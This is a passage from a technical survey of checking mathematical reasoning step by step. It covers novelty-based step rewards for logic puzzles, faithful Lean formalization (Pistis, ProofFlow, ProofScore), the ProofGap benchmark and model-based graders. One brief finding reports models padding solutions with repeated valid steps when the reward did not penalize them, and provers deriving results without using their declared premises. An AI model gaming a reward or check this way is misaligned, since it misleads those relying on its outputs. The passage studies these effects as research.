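- z is **valid** if it follows from D and C and is consistent with them.
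- z is **tautological** if it follows from D alone.
- z is **novel** if it is valid but not tautological, doesn't follow from D and E without the clues, and isn't equivalent to any one clue.
- z is **contradictory** if D, C, E and z can't all be true.

To see how the definitions work, suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal own a cat, a dog and a fish, one each. The clues are that Ben owns the dog and that Ann doesn't own the cat.

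| Step | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ann owns exactly one pet | Tautological | The rules already imply it |
| Ben owns the dog | Valid, not novel | It repeats a clue |
| Ann owns the fish | Novel | It needs the clue about Ann |
| Cal owns the cat | Valid, not novel | It follows from the rules and the previous two steps |
| Cal owns the fish | Contradictory | Ann already owns the fish |

The novelty test leaves out the clues because every valid step follows from them, so no valid step would count as novel if they were included. But the step that gives Cal the cat completes the solution and still doesn't count as novel, because it only combines earlier steps. In mathematics, the same definition would exclude a lot of ordinary reasoning, such as going from 2d = 6 to d = 3, and would count two clues joined by "and" as novel. The definition therefore suits puzzles with many clues better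 than mathematical proofs.

The reward R for a solution combines these verdicts with the accuracy of the answer, a:

R = 0.15 · parsed + 0.10 · format + 0.60 · a + (0.5 + 0.5 · a) · (0.40 · novelty + 0.30 · consistency − 0.15 · contradictions)

"Parsed" and "format" reward output that a program can read, and "consistency" rewards steps that are compatible with the final answer. The last part applies only if the model's translations of the clues don't contradict each other. The factor in front of it makes good steps count twice as much when the answer is right.

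The table shows the share of puzzles solved on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. "Answer reward" is the better of two versions trained without any reward for steps.

| Model | Answer reward | Step rewards without novelty | All step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.6% | 19.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.3% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 49.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.9% | 69.4% | 77.9% |

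Ali and colleagues also tested the models on questions from law-school admission tests and on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Across all three benchmarks and four models, the full reward beat the answer reward by 5 to 16 points. On ZebraLogic, step rewards without the novelty part did worse than the answer reward for three of the four models.

Checking that each step is valid isn't enough, because a solution can repeat valid steps. In the puzzles that Qwen3 4B solved, 98% of its readable formal steps were valid without the novelty reward and 99% with it, but the average solution had 35 steps without the reward and 22 with it. The longer solutions probably contained a lot of repetition.

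We can test whether a mathematical proof needs a step by deleting the step and checking the rest again. If everything still passes, the formal proof didn't need it, but the written argument may have, because a tool like Sledgehammer can often derive the missing claim by itself.

### A formal proof by another route

A proof assistant can also accept a formal proof that uses a different argument from the written one. Wang, Yang and colleagues show this with a competition problem in *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025). Three natural numbers a, m and c sum to 12, and the task is to show that amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112. The written solution rewrites the expression as (a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1) − 13. It then uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to show that the product is largest when all three numbers are 4, which gives 125 −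 13 = 112.

The Lean proof skips the written algebra and goes through the possible combinations of values. Each number is between 0 and 12, so there are at most 2,197 combinations. A mistake in the algebra would therefore not affect this proof. For problems like this, the system's prompt includes advice to ignore the original proof and enumerate the cases.

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem more closely, using Lean and Euclid's *Elements*. Proposition 6 of Book I states that if triangle ABC has equal angles at B and C, then sides AB and AC are equal. Euclid argues by contradiction. If the sides differ, one is longer, say AB. He marks a point D on AB so that DB equals AC. Two sides of triangle DBC and the angle between them then equal those of triangle ACB, so the triangles are equal, which is impossible because DBC is only part of ACB.

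Lean accepts three quite different proofs of this proposition:

- One uses the triangle's symmetry to place it on a mirrored copy of itself, which gives AB = AC immediately. It has no point D and no contradiction.
- An earlier formalization keeps Euclid's outline but proves both cases, AB longer and AC longer, where Euclid treats only one. It also leaves several of his sentences to an automatic tactic.
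- Mao and colleagues' version has a formal step for each of Euclid's sentences. It also proves the symmetry that allows Euclid to treat only one case, which he leaves unstated.

Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so a successful check does not show how the statement was proved. Isabelle has the same limitation because its kernel returns a theorem without comparing the proof with any written solution.

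Mao and colleagues therefore set five conditions that a formal proof must meet to follow a written one:

| Condition | Meaning | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The segments, put together in order, give back the whole text | A program |
| Atomicity | Each segment makes a single assertion | People |
| Atomic faithfulness | The formal version of each assertion and its stated assumptions keeps the meaning | People |
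| Order | The formal assertions come in the same order as in the text | A program |
| Citation | Any proposition that a segment cites appears earlier in the formal proof | A program |

Lean separately checks that the proof compiles without `sorry`. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, the citation condition requires the cited proposition to appear earlier, but doesn't require the step to depend on it. The formal proof also can't match the text perfectly, because it must fill in things that the text leaves out.

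The Pistis system produced proofs for 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. Readers who knew Lean compared these proofs with the earlier formalization without knowing which was which, and preferred Pistis in 62% of the overall judgments. Following the text also revealed 52 gaps, two of which were wrong citations in the English edition. One of these cites a proposition on halving an angle where Euclid halves a line.

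Pistis can also reject an argument for a true theorem. An AI-written proof of Proposition 5, which says that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles, claimed that a certain angle was a right angle. Pistis proved in Lean that this was false. A prover that did not have to follow the written steps could have proved the proposition without checking the false claim.

### ProofFlow's dependency graph

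ProofFlow, the Lean system by Cabral and colleagues, uses a graph to keep the formal proof faithful to the original argument. Each node is a definition, an intermediate claim (a lemma), or a condition or conclusion of the theorem. An arrow from u to v means that the proof of v uses u.

A language model first builds the graph from the written proof. A program then checks that no node depends on a later one, that there are no cycles, and that every node except the theorem's conclusions has an outgoing arrow. If a check fails, the model revises the graph. The outgoing-arrow requirement rules out unused steps, so if the solution contains an unused remark, the model has to remove it or invent a use for it.

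Next, a model turns each node into a separate Lean statement whose premises are only the nodes with arrows to it. Another model writes the proofs. In one example, the theorem says that a real number x with x⁵ + 7x³ + 5x ≥ x⁴ + x² + 8 can't be negative. The written proof supposes that x is negative and shows that the inequality fails:

| Node | Claim | Lemmas it may use |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | If x < 0, then x⁵, 7x³ and 5x are negative | None |
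| L2 | If x < 0, then their sum is negative | L1 |
| L3 | If x < 0, then x⁴, x² and 8 are positive | None |
| L4 | If x < 0, then their sum is positive | L3 |
| Conclusion | If the inequality holds, then x ≥ 0 | L2 and L4 |

Each lemma carries the temporary assumption x < 0 as an "if", so no assumption can stay open by accident. We could write the same thing in Isabelle by giving the conclusion its own lemma:

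```
lemma conclusion:
  fixes x :: real
  assumes L2: "x < 0 ⟶ x^5 + 7*x^3 + 5*x < 0"
      and L4: "x < 0 ⟶ x^4 + x^2 + 8 > 0"
  shows "x^5 + 7*x^3 + 5*x ≥ x^4 + x^2 + 8 ⟶ x ≥ 0"
  sledgehammer
```

If Isabelle checks each lemma in its own file, Sledgehammer can't use L1 or L3 to prove the theorem. But it could still find a proof that uses neither of the declared premises, L2 and L4. Mao and colleagues raise this objection to ProofFlow, which doesn't verify that the proof of a step uses the step's declared premises.

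Cabral and colleagues restrict the premises in response to StepProof, which makes all earlier steps available. When they tested a version of ProofFlow without this restriction, it took shortcuts. In one problem, an arithmetic sequence has a₁ = 5 and a₃ = 11, and the task is to find a₅. The written proof finds the common difference, d = 3, and substitutes it into a₅ = a₁ + 4d. The unrestricted version proved all the steps leading to d = 3, but then derived a₅ = 17 without using any of them.

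A dependency graph has to represent one particular argument. Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, points out that an arrow means this proof uses a fact, though other proofs may not need it. If a solution proves the same claim in two ways, the graph must also keep the two sets of premises separate, because merging them would suggest that the claim needs both.

One can also reconstruct a graph from a finished Lean proof. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) does this by comparing the proof states after each step, and it recovered 19 of 22 arrows in one proof. But matching the Lean code to the written sentences can fail if the two follow different strategies.

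### ProofScore

Cabral and colleagues measure the quality of a formalization with a number they call ProofScore. For a proof with n steps, it is:

ProofScore = (1/n) · Σ fᵢ · cᵢ · dᵢ

Here fᵢ is a language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of how well the formal version of step i keeps the meaning. cᵢ is 1 if the Lean code compiles and 0 otherwise, and dᵢ is 1 if the step's dependencies match an accepted graph of the written proof and 0 otherwise. A step that replaces ≥ with > in its conclusion scores 0, while one that only reorders the terms of a sum scores 0.67.

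The benchmark's 184 theorems come from areas such as number theory, real analysis and probability. Language models drew up the reference graphs, which have 8.4 nodes on average, and people checked them. These are the results from the latest version of the paper, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, with up to five attempts at each stage and models in reasoning mode:

| Method | ProofScore | Steps that compile | Whole proofs that compile |
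|---|---|---|---|
| ProofFlow | 0.545 | 74.2% | 37.5% |
| ProofFlow with all earlier steps available | 0.417 | 68.1% | 35.3% |
| Whole proof at once | 0.279 | Not measured | 57.1% |
| One step at a time, as in StepProof | 0.029 | 12.9% | 11.9% |

The step-by-step method scored 0.046 without reasoning mode, slightly better than with it, and the paper's headline comparison uses that score. In the first version, from October 2025, ProofFlow also scored 0.545, but the whole-proof method scored 0.123 and the step-by-step method 0.072. The compile rate for whole proofs rose even more between versions, from 14.1% to 57.1%. The later version uses Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, for these two methods in reasoning mode.

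Whole-proof translation therefore produced more complete proofs than ProofFlow, although its ProofScore is about half as high, partly because of how the two are scored. If seven of eight steps are perfect and the last one doesn't compile, ProofFlow scores 0.875, but whole-proof translation scores 0 because it gets a single score for the entire proof.

Some of the gap between the two versions of ProofFlow, which score 0.545 and 0.417, comes from how dᵢ is defined. In the restricted version, dᵢ is automatically 1 for every step, even if the proof ignores the step's premises, while a language model judges the dependencies in the other version. The compile rates don't depend on dᵢ, and they suggest that limiting the premises also helps the prover.

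Most of ProofFlow's failures come from translation. Of 1,737 steps in the restricted version, 53.3% had no error, 38.9% had a faulty translation, and the prover failed on another 5.6%. For the remaining 2.2%, the system proved the negation of the step and so attributed the error to the written proof. One of these steps contained the equation 3a³ − 3a²b − 3ab² + 3b³ = (a² − b²)(a − b), but the left side is three times the right.

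### When the author's route matters

If the aim is to establish a theorem, it doesn't matter how the proof reaches it. Someone who verifies an operating system or adds a result to a library needs only a correct statement and a proof that the proof assistant's kernel accepts, so a prover should be free to enumerate cases, skip steps or find its own argument. The same is true when a system checks only whether a model's final answer is right.

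The formal proof must follow the same route as the written argument if the aim is to judge that argument, as in grading a student's proof, refereeing a paper or labeling steps to train a process reward model. Otherwise the formal proof can pass even though the argument contains a mistake, as happened with the flawed drafts in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*.

A checker can first require the prover to follow the written steps and, if that fails, let it search for any proof of the goal. If the search succeeds, the claim is true, and the first attempt failed because of the written argument, its translation or the prover's inability to follow it. The reader can then look for a missing justification instead of a wrong answer.

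## How much better do models do on single steps than on whole problems?

Models do much better on single steps than on whole problems in ProofGap, a Lean benchmark that tests both. Small models trained to write Lean proofs solved about a third of the steps but only 3% to 4% of the exercises that the steps come from. The two strongest general-purpose models tested each solved 88% of a smaller sample of steps, but only 21% and 14% of the matching exercises.

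### One exercise, many tasks

Xie and colleagues built ProofGap from 3,015 exercises in Boris Demidovich's textbook *Problems in Mathematical Analysis* and a published set of solutions. They used the intermediate language Relaxed NFL to divide the solutions into 26,116 steps and turn each step into a separate proof task of the form Γ ⊢ P. The exercises have a mean of 8.66 steps and a median of 7.

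One step, for example, differentiates both sides of f(x) = f(−x) to get f′(x) = −f′(−x). The model is given the first equation and the fact that f is differentiable, and has to prove only the second equation. On a whole exercise, a model gets only the problem's premises and has to find any intermediate results itself.

For each step and each exercise, the model writes eight proofs of at most 8,192 tokens, without seeing Lean's errors. It succeeds if Lean accepts at least one. Every task has a hidden reference proof that Lean accepts, so the model never fails because a statement is unprovable.

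The table shows the results of three provers with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the full benchmark.

| | Goedel-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Kimina-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps solved | 35.39% | 33.27% | 31.99% |
| Whole exercises solved | 4.28% | 3.32% | 2.92% |
| Failed exercises with at least one step solved | 78.03% | 75.88% | 72.39% |
| Failed exercises with at least half of the steps solved | 22.59% | 20.24% | 18.79% |
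| Failed exercises with at least three quarters solved | 4.99% | 4.46% | 4.68% |

The last three rows show partial progress that a whole-exercise score doesn't count. Goedel-Prover solved 129 whole exercises. In about 144 others, it failed to prove the whole exercise but solved at least three quarters of the steps. It may still have been far from a full proof in those, because the missing step may be the hard one and the model was given the earlier results for each step.

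Textbook steps in analysis are also much harder to check than grade-school arithmetic. Lean's `simp` proved 1.88% of the textbook steps, and eight standard tactics together proved 11.20%.

### Stronger models

Xie and colleagues tested five general-purpose models on a subset of 280 steps and the 280 exercises they came from. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 246 steps (87.86%), but GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 60 exercises (21.43%) and Claude only 39 (13.93%). GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, solved 65% of the steps, far more than any of the small provers, but fewer whole exercises than they did. A model's step score therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it can write a complete proof.

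Some steps take many lines to prove in Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every step whose reference proof has one or two lines, but only 60% of those whose reference proof has 16 or more. Claude solved 66% of these long steps, and GLM-5.2 solved 11%.

The results also vary by topic. The first number in each table cell is the share of steps solved, and the second is the share of exercises solved. Goedel-Prover's figures are for the full benchmark, and the others are for the subset, which has 40 exercises per topic.

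| Topic | Goedel-Prover-V2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, limits and continuity | 44.4% / 8.9% | 95.0% / 55.0% | 87.5% / 37.5% |
| Indefinite and definite integrals | 32.4% / 1.8% | 90.0% / 2.5% | 92.5% / 2.5% |
| Parameter integrals | 20.4% / 1.0% | 77.5% / 7.5% | 82.5% / 2.5% |

A parameter integral is an integral whose value depends on another variable, as the integral of e^(−xy) over x depends on y. Proofs about such integrals often exchange a limit and an integral, which is valid only under certain conditions. The three small provers solved 18% to 20% of these steps, but Goedel-Prover solved only one of the 100 whole exercises and the other two solved none.

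For the two stronger models, the gap is even wider on ordinary integrals. Both solved at least 90% of the steps but only one exercise in 40.

### Chained success

A simple calculation seems to explain the gap. If a solution has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the whole solution succeeds only when every step does, then its chance of success is

pⁿ

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives this formula and states its assumptions, including that steps fail independently. With p = 0.88 and n = 7, the result is about 41%, so even a model that rarely fails on a single step would fail on most exercises.

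The table compares this prediction with the actual results on the 280-item subset, using each model's exact step score as p and the full benchmark's median of 7 steps as n.

| Model | Steps solved (p) | Predicted exercises (p⁷) | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.86% | 40.4% | 21.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.86% | 40.4% | 13.93% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.07% | 23.0% | 8.93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.50% | 6.4% | 5.00% |
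| GLM-5.2 | 65.00% | 4.9% | 3.21% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39.64% | 0.15% | 5.71% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 39.29% | 0.14% | 7.14% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35.71% | 0.07% | 4.29% |

The formula predicts that the three strongest models solve about two to three times as many exercises as they do, and that the small provers solve far fewer than they do. For the two models in between, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the predictions are too high with the median number of steps as n, but fall to 3.3% and 2.4%, which is too low, with the mean of 8.66.

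Neither average applies directly to the subset. Xie and colleagues chose its steps by topic and by the length of the reference proof, taking ten from each of 28 combinations. Because they sampled steps rather than exercises, an exercise with many steps was more likely to be included, so the 280 exercises may be longer than usual. With n = 12, the formula would match GPT-5.6 Sol's result almost exactly. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude have the same p and different results, so no single n can match both results.

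On the full benchmark, where the averages apply, the formula's predictions are still far off for the small provers. For Goedel-Prover, p⁷ is 0.07%, which predicts about two solved exercises out of 3,015, but the prover solved 129.

### Why the formula fails

Success tends to cluster within exercises. Goedel-Prover solved an average of 75% of the steps in the exercises that it also solved as a whole, and 29% in the others. In a more extreme case, a prover that solved every step in a third of the exercises and none in the rest would have a step score of 33%. It would solve all the steps in 33% of the exercises, while the formula predicts 0.05%.

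Differences in length have a similar effect, because a few short exercises can raise the average success rate a lot. If half of the exercises had one step and half had 13, the average length would still be 7 steps, but a prover with p = 0.35 would succeed on about 17.5% of them instead of 0.06%.

A whole proof can also take a different route from the textbook's. The 75% figure is evidence of this, since Goedel-Prover proved some exercises without being able to prove all of the textbook's steps. The formula predicts how often a model can prove every step of one particular solution, but being able to do so is neither necessary nor sufficient for proving the theorem.

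Skill at single steps isn't enough to solve a whole exercise, because the exercise supplies no intermediate results. In a step task, the textbook has already chosen the next claim and established everything before it. In a whole exercise, the model has to choose the claims, prove them and fit them together within 8,192 tokens. The small provers face the same difficulties, but their predicted scores are so close to zero that solving a few easy exercises is enough to exceed them.

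The step tasks also get more computation in total, because eight attempts at each of seven steps make 56 attempts, compared with eight at the whole exercise. Xie and colleagues point out that they gave the same budget to each task, not to each exercise. Single-attempt scores avoid part of this problem, but the formula still overestimates how many exercises the strongest model solves. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 79.29% of the steps on one attempt. For n = 7, the formula predicts that it would solve 19.7% of the exercises, but it solved 12.99%.

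### What ProofGap leaves out

ProofGap starts from formal statements, so it doesn't measure whether a model can translate a sentence faithfully. It also contains no wrong steps, so its scores don't show how well a prover would help catch mistakes.

These failure rates can be used to estimate how many false alarms a prover would raise. Suppose 10% of the steps are wrong, as in the earlier example with `simp`. If a prover failed on 12% of the correct steps, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the subset, 52% of the steps it couldn't prove would be correct. At Goedel-Prover's 65% failure rate on the full benchmark, 85% would be.

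The low scores on whole exercises also depend on the test format. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 341 tasks from advanced mathematics, where the model has to prove a Lean theorem, usually after building missing definitions and lemmas. On the 230 tasks that require only one proof, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 when it had to answer in a single request without tools. It solved 163 when it could run Lean, search the library and revise its work, at a cost of up to $200 per task.

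Lean's feedback seems to matter most. In a smaller test with 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with all the tools and 4 without the two that ran Lean. ProofGap's whole-exercise scores are therefore a poor measure of what the same models can do when they can use a proof assistant. Feedback would probably raise the step scores too, but the strongest models' step scores have much less room to rise.

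Newer models do even better. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 281 of the 341 tasks (82%), including 66 that none of the other eight models solved.

Arnal and colleagues also found that the success rate, averaged over the nine models, was 66.4% on tasks requiring one proof and 32.5% on tasks requiring more than one. The median task in the second group requires five proofs, for which the pⁿ formula predicts a success rate of only 13%. The comparison is rough, because each of these proofs can be a large project rather than a single step, but it suggests that success also clusters when models can use tools.

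In these tests, Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with access to the textbook's written proof and 200 without it, which is not a statistically significant difference. So the advantage of ProofGap's step tasks may come more from supplying earlier results as formal facts, which the model can use without proving them, than from revealing the textbook's plan.

### Correct proofs in English, failed proofs in Lean

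A model that fails on a whole formal proof may still be able to work out how to solve the problem. In *MA-ProofBench*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 undergraduate analysis problems and 100 from doctoral qualifying exams. Experts wrote the Lean statements, and at least two of three independent reviewers had to approve each one.

GPT-5.5 did best in Lean, solving 16% of the undergraduate problems and 5% of the doctoral ones in eight attempts. Pu and colleagues then asked three open-weight models for one ordinary English proof of each problem and had GPT-5.5 grade them.

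| Problems solved, out of 100 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, English, 1 attempt | 90 | 85 | 66 |
| Undergraduate, Lean, 32 attempts | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Doctoral, English, 1 attempt | 75 | 66 | 42 |
| Doctoral, Lean, 32 attempts | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The English scores rely on GPT-5.5's judgment, but its mistakes would have to be enormous to explain differences this large. GLM-5.1 was the best of the three in English but did worse than DeepSeek in Lean, so writing formal proofs is partly a separate skill.

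Pu and colleagues examined failed Lean proofs from three models and found two main causes. The models cited library results that don't exist or misnamed real ones, and they left parts of the proof unfinished. Some proofs used a general-purpose tactic for an argument far too hard for it, and others contained `sorry`. *MathAdv* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Lean, where many failed proofs start from a reasonable idea but skip a necessary step or cite an invented lemma.

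Dividing the proof into steps helps to locate such a failure, but a model can invent a lemma in a single step too.

### Steps from existing formal proofs

*FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes its steps from Lean proofs that people had already written about optimization and probability in machine learning. Its tool turns a line of a proof into a new theorem, taking the assumptions from the proof state before that line and the goal from the state after it. The tool can also do this with several lines together, which produces harder tasks.

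The benchmark has 4,937 tasks, about four fifths of which each come from a single line of a Lean proof. The best prover, a 7-billion-parameter model called STP, solved 27.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 63.2% in 32 attempts. These scores are not directly comparable with ProofGap's because the mathematics and the number of attempts differ, and because a line in a Lean proof is a different unit from a step in a textbook solution.

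Longer segments were harder. With 128 attempts, STP solved 55.5% of the three-line tasks and 33.4% of the five-line tasks. The pⁿ formula fits fairly well here: a success rate of about 81% per line would give 53% and 35%. But two data points are weak evidence, and Yang and colleagues did not test the provers on the complete theorems.

They did test two possible ways to help a prover with a step:

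- **Supplying lemmas.** On tasks that need a library result, they gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2 a list of ten candidates that included the right ones. Its score with 32 attempts rose from 58.4% to 69.3%. STP, however, did slightly worse with the list.
- **Reasoning first.** DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 62.1% of all the tasks when it wrote the proof directly, but only 39.5% when it first reasoned at length in ordinary language. Yang and colleagues suggest that models trained on competition problems overthink short, routine steps.

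### Isabelle

No one seems to have made a comparison for Isabelle like ProofGap's. The published figures cover either steps or whole theorems, and they come from different sources and were obtained under different conditions.

The StepProof experiments by Hu and colleagues come closest to answering this question, but they report how many solutions had half or all of their steps verified, not what share of all steps passed. They also count bad translations as failures, while ProofGap excludes them.

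Other Isabelle results use complete goals from existing libraries:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone on 1,240 goals, in 2010 | 48% proved |
| A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on 2,962 goals from the Archive of Formal Proofs | 69.1% in one attempt, 79.2% in eight |

*Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) describes the experiment by Böhme and Nipkow that produced the first result. The second result is from *IsaMini* (2025), in which Xu, Wang and colleagues trained models to write proofs in a simplified language they designed to replace Isar. Zhang and colleagues also counted whole theorems in their seL4 work, with up to 256 attempts at each.

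A goal in these tests can be a major theorem or a trivial lemma. Xu, Wang and colleagues' improved version of Sledgehammer proved 43% of the results in their translation of the Archive without intermediate steps. Many of these "whole proofs" may therefore be no harder than one step of a textbook solution.

Their results also suggest that the gap between steps and whole proofs could differ in Isabelle. A model that wrote ordinary Isar proved 40.2% of the goals in one attempt, and adding the improved Sledgehammer raised this to 63.9%. With automation this strong, a model can write mainly the outline of a proof and leave many of the steps to Isabelle, whereas the models in ProofGap had to write every step.

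## Can model graders or whole-proof formalization replace step checks by a prover?

There are two main alternatives to checking a model's steps with a prover. A language model can grade the steps in English, which avoids translating them into a formal language, or an AI agent can formalize the whole argument so that the proof assistant checks all of it. Both improved a lot in 2026.

### Language models as graders

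The simplest grader is a language model that reads a problem and a numbered solution and judges whether each step is correct. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a difficult test for such graders. Three leading models of 2025 attempted recent problems from olympiads and similar competitions, and experts spent more than 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. They marked 780 as wrong. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

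GPT-5 was the best grader, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. This is the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing gives 50%. Weak graders mostly failed by accepting wrong steps. The published scores for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Process reward models also did poorly. One that scored 78.3 at finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions scored 37.3 on the same task here.

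Hard2Verify's labels follow a stricter rule than a prover's step check, because they also count a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake. Suppose a nine-step solution makes a mistake in step 4 and every later step depends on it. Hard2Verify counts six wrong steps. A perfect check of the form Γ ⊢ P could flag only step 4, because it takes that step as given when it tests the later ones. It would find only 17% of the steps labeled wrong, so a prover's score on this benchmark would be a poor measure of how well it checks steps.

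### Pseudo-Formalization

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites a proof in ordinary language but gives it the structure of a formal proof. The rewritten proof is a series of modules, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and a proof of the conclusion.

Two graphs connect the modules. The dependency graph, like the one in ProofFlow, shows which modules use the conclusions of others, and it must not contain cycles. The other graph records which premises a module inherits, so that a lemma can use "let S be a vector space" from the proposition it belongs to. A module can inherit from only one parent, because two parents might have conflicting premises.

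The full procedure has four stages:

1. **Translation.** The model rewrites the proof, under instructions not to repair it. It then compares each module with the original and revises the rewrite if the meaning has changed. On Hard2Verify, it gets up to three attempts.
2. **Block verification.** The model checks one module at a time. It takes the conclusions of the modules that this one uses as given, but checks that their premises hold here.
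3. **Calibration.** The model compares the resulting objections with the original proof and discards those that are trivial or come from the rewriting. It can also add errors that the module checks missed.
4. **Pessimistic pooling.** The system repeats the process *k* times and flags a step if any of the runs flags it.

Block verification is close to a prover's step check, with a language model in place of Isabelle. In one solution to an olympiad problem, an early result is that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly uses this as if all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign, but S could contain 1 and −2. The rewriting put the early result next to the lemma that relied on it, and the model caught the mistake.

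Barkallah and colleagues also prove that if the modules are short and the premises come from only a few levels up, the amount of text needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the proof. They expect this to help because language models become less reliable as their input gets longer. The theorem limits the length of the input but doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are right.

Pooling catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. With eight independent runs, a 50% chance of catching an error becomes 99.6%, but a 5% chance of a false alarm becomes 34%. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual increases are probably smaller.

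The opposite rule applies to a prover, where one success is enough. If Isabelle proves a formal statement in one of 64 attempts, the 63 failures don't matter, because the kernel has accepted a proof. Extra attempts can only help, as long as the formal statement stays the same.

### Results on three sets of proofs

Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with having the same language model read the whole proof in one call. Both methods used pooling. Precision is the share of flagged errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that a method flags.

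| Test set | Pseudo-Formalization | Reading the whole proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify, 8 runs | Recall about 90%, with 28% fewer false flags per proof | Recall about 90% |
| 100 arXiv papers with 109 known errors, 8 runs | Recall roughly 60%, precision low | Recall and precision both lower |
| First Proof, 16 proofs with 24 errors, 1 run | Recall 66%, precision 77% | Recall 54%, precision 76% |

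On Hard2Verify, Pseudo-Formalization identified wrong steps with higher precision at the same recall. When the task was only to decide whether a solution contained any error, its recall was much higher, but its precision wasn't consistently better.

The arXiv papers contain errors that their authors later corrected. Both methods raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some of these objections may be valid, since authors don't always disclose every mistake, so the true precision could be higher than measured. But an objection also counts as a match if it identifies the right theorem but gives the wrong reason, which makes both methods look better than they are.

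The First Proof data is small but has better labels. The First Proof project collects problems from mathematicians' own research and has experts referee the AI solutions. An objection counts as a match here only if it describes the error correctly. The difference in recall is about three errors out of 24. Repeated runs raised Pseudo-Formalization's recall to 71% but hardly changed the simpler method's recall.

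Pseudo-Formalization also takes more than 20 model calls per run, compared with one for reading the whole proof. A Hard2Verify solution has about ten modules, each of which needs a faithfulness check and a correctness check, and the rewriting and calibration add further calls.

### Grading one step at a time

To find out which parts of the method matter, Barkallah and colleagues tested it on Hard2Verify with parts removed.

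| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| No faithfulness check | Slightly worse than the full method, but about a quarter cheaper |
| Rewritten proof graded in a single call | Better than reading the original, worse than the full method |
| No calibration, so every objection counts | Worse than reading the original |
| Each original step graded separately, with the full solution in view | Fewer false alarms but lower recall |
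| Each original step graded with only the problem in view | Worst of all |

Grading the original steps separately takes about as many calls as checking the modules, so the extra computation doesn't explain the full method's advantage. Even when given the full solution, this variant needed six runs, or about 56 calls, to match the recall of a single call on the whole solution. The rewriting seems to help mainly because it states what each part of the proof assumes.

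This grader is given only the problem and the step, so its task is harder than Isabelle's, which has the earlier claims in Γ. The labels also count a step as a mistake if it inherits an earlier error, which the grader can't detect. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence against step checks by a prover.

The result without calibration matters more for provers because many objections to the rewritten proof did not apply to the original. Isabelle can likewise reject a correct step when its translation is bad. An Isabelle pipeline might benefit from a similar calibration stage, in which a model compares each failed step with the original sentence before labeling the step wrong.

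### Theoria

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, apply a similar idea to expert questions in many subjects. Their system rewrites an answer as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact from the problem. Language models judge each change separately, and the system certifies the answer only if every change passes.

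Theoria certified 105 of 185 answers, and 91.4% of those matched the answer key. But simply asking a model how confident it was in each answer worked just as well. The 105 answers with the highest confidence scores were right 92.4% of the time with one model and 93.3% with another.

Theoria caught 90 of the errors planted in 95 proofs, while a model that read each proof as a whole caught 79. Nine of the 11 additional catches were hidden premises, which are assumptions that a proof uses without stating. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. Provers tend to expose hidden premises too, as in VeriCoT.

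### What graders gain and lose

A model grader doesn't need a formal library or valid syntax. One of the First Proof problems concerns von Neumann algebras, a topic in advanced analysis. A model can read a proof about them even if nobody has formalized the necessary definitions. It can also accept a citation of a published theorem, while Isabelle can use the theorem only if someone has formalized it or adds it as an assumption.

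A model grader has no kernel, so no formal proof supports its approval of a step, even if it repeats the check. Pseudo-Formalization uses the same model to rewrite the proof, check the modules and review the objections, so a misunderstanding can survive all three stages.

A prover can still improve on a good grader, as FaithSieve's Lean checks did for GPT-5.4. But that gain depended on faithful translation into Lean, a requirement that a grader working in English can partly avoid.

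### Formalizing a whole textbook in Isabelle

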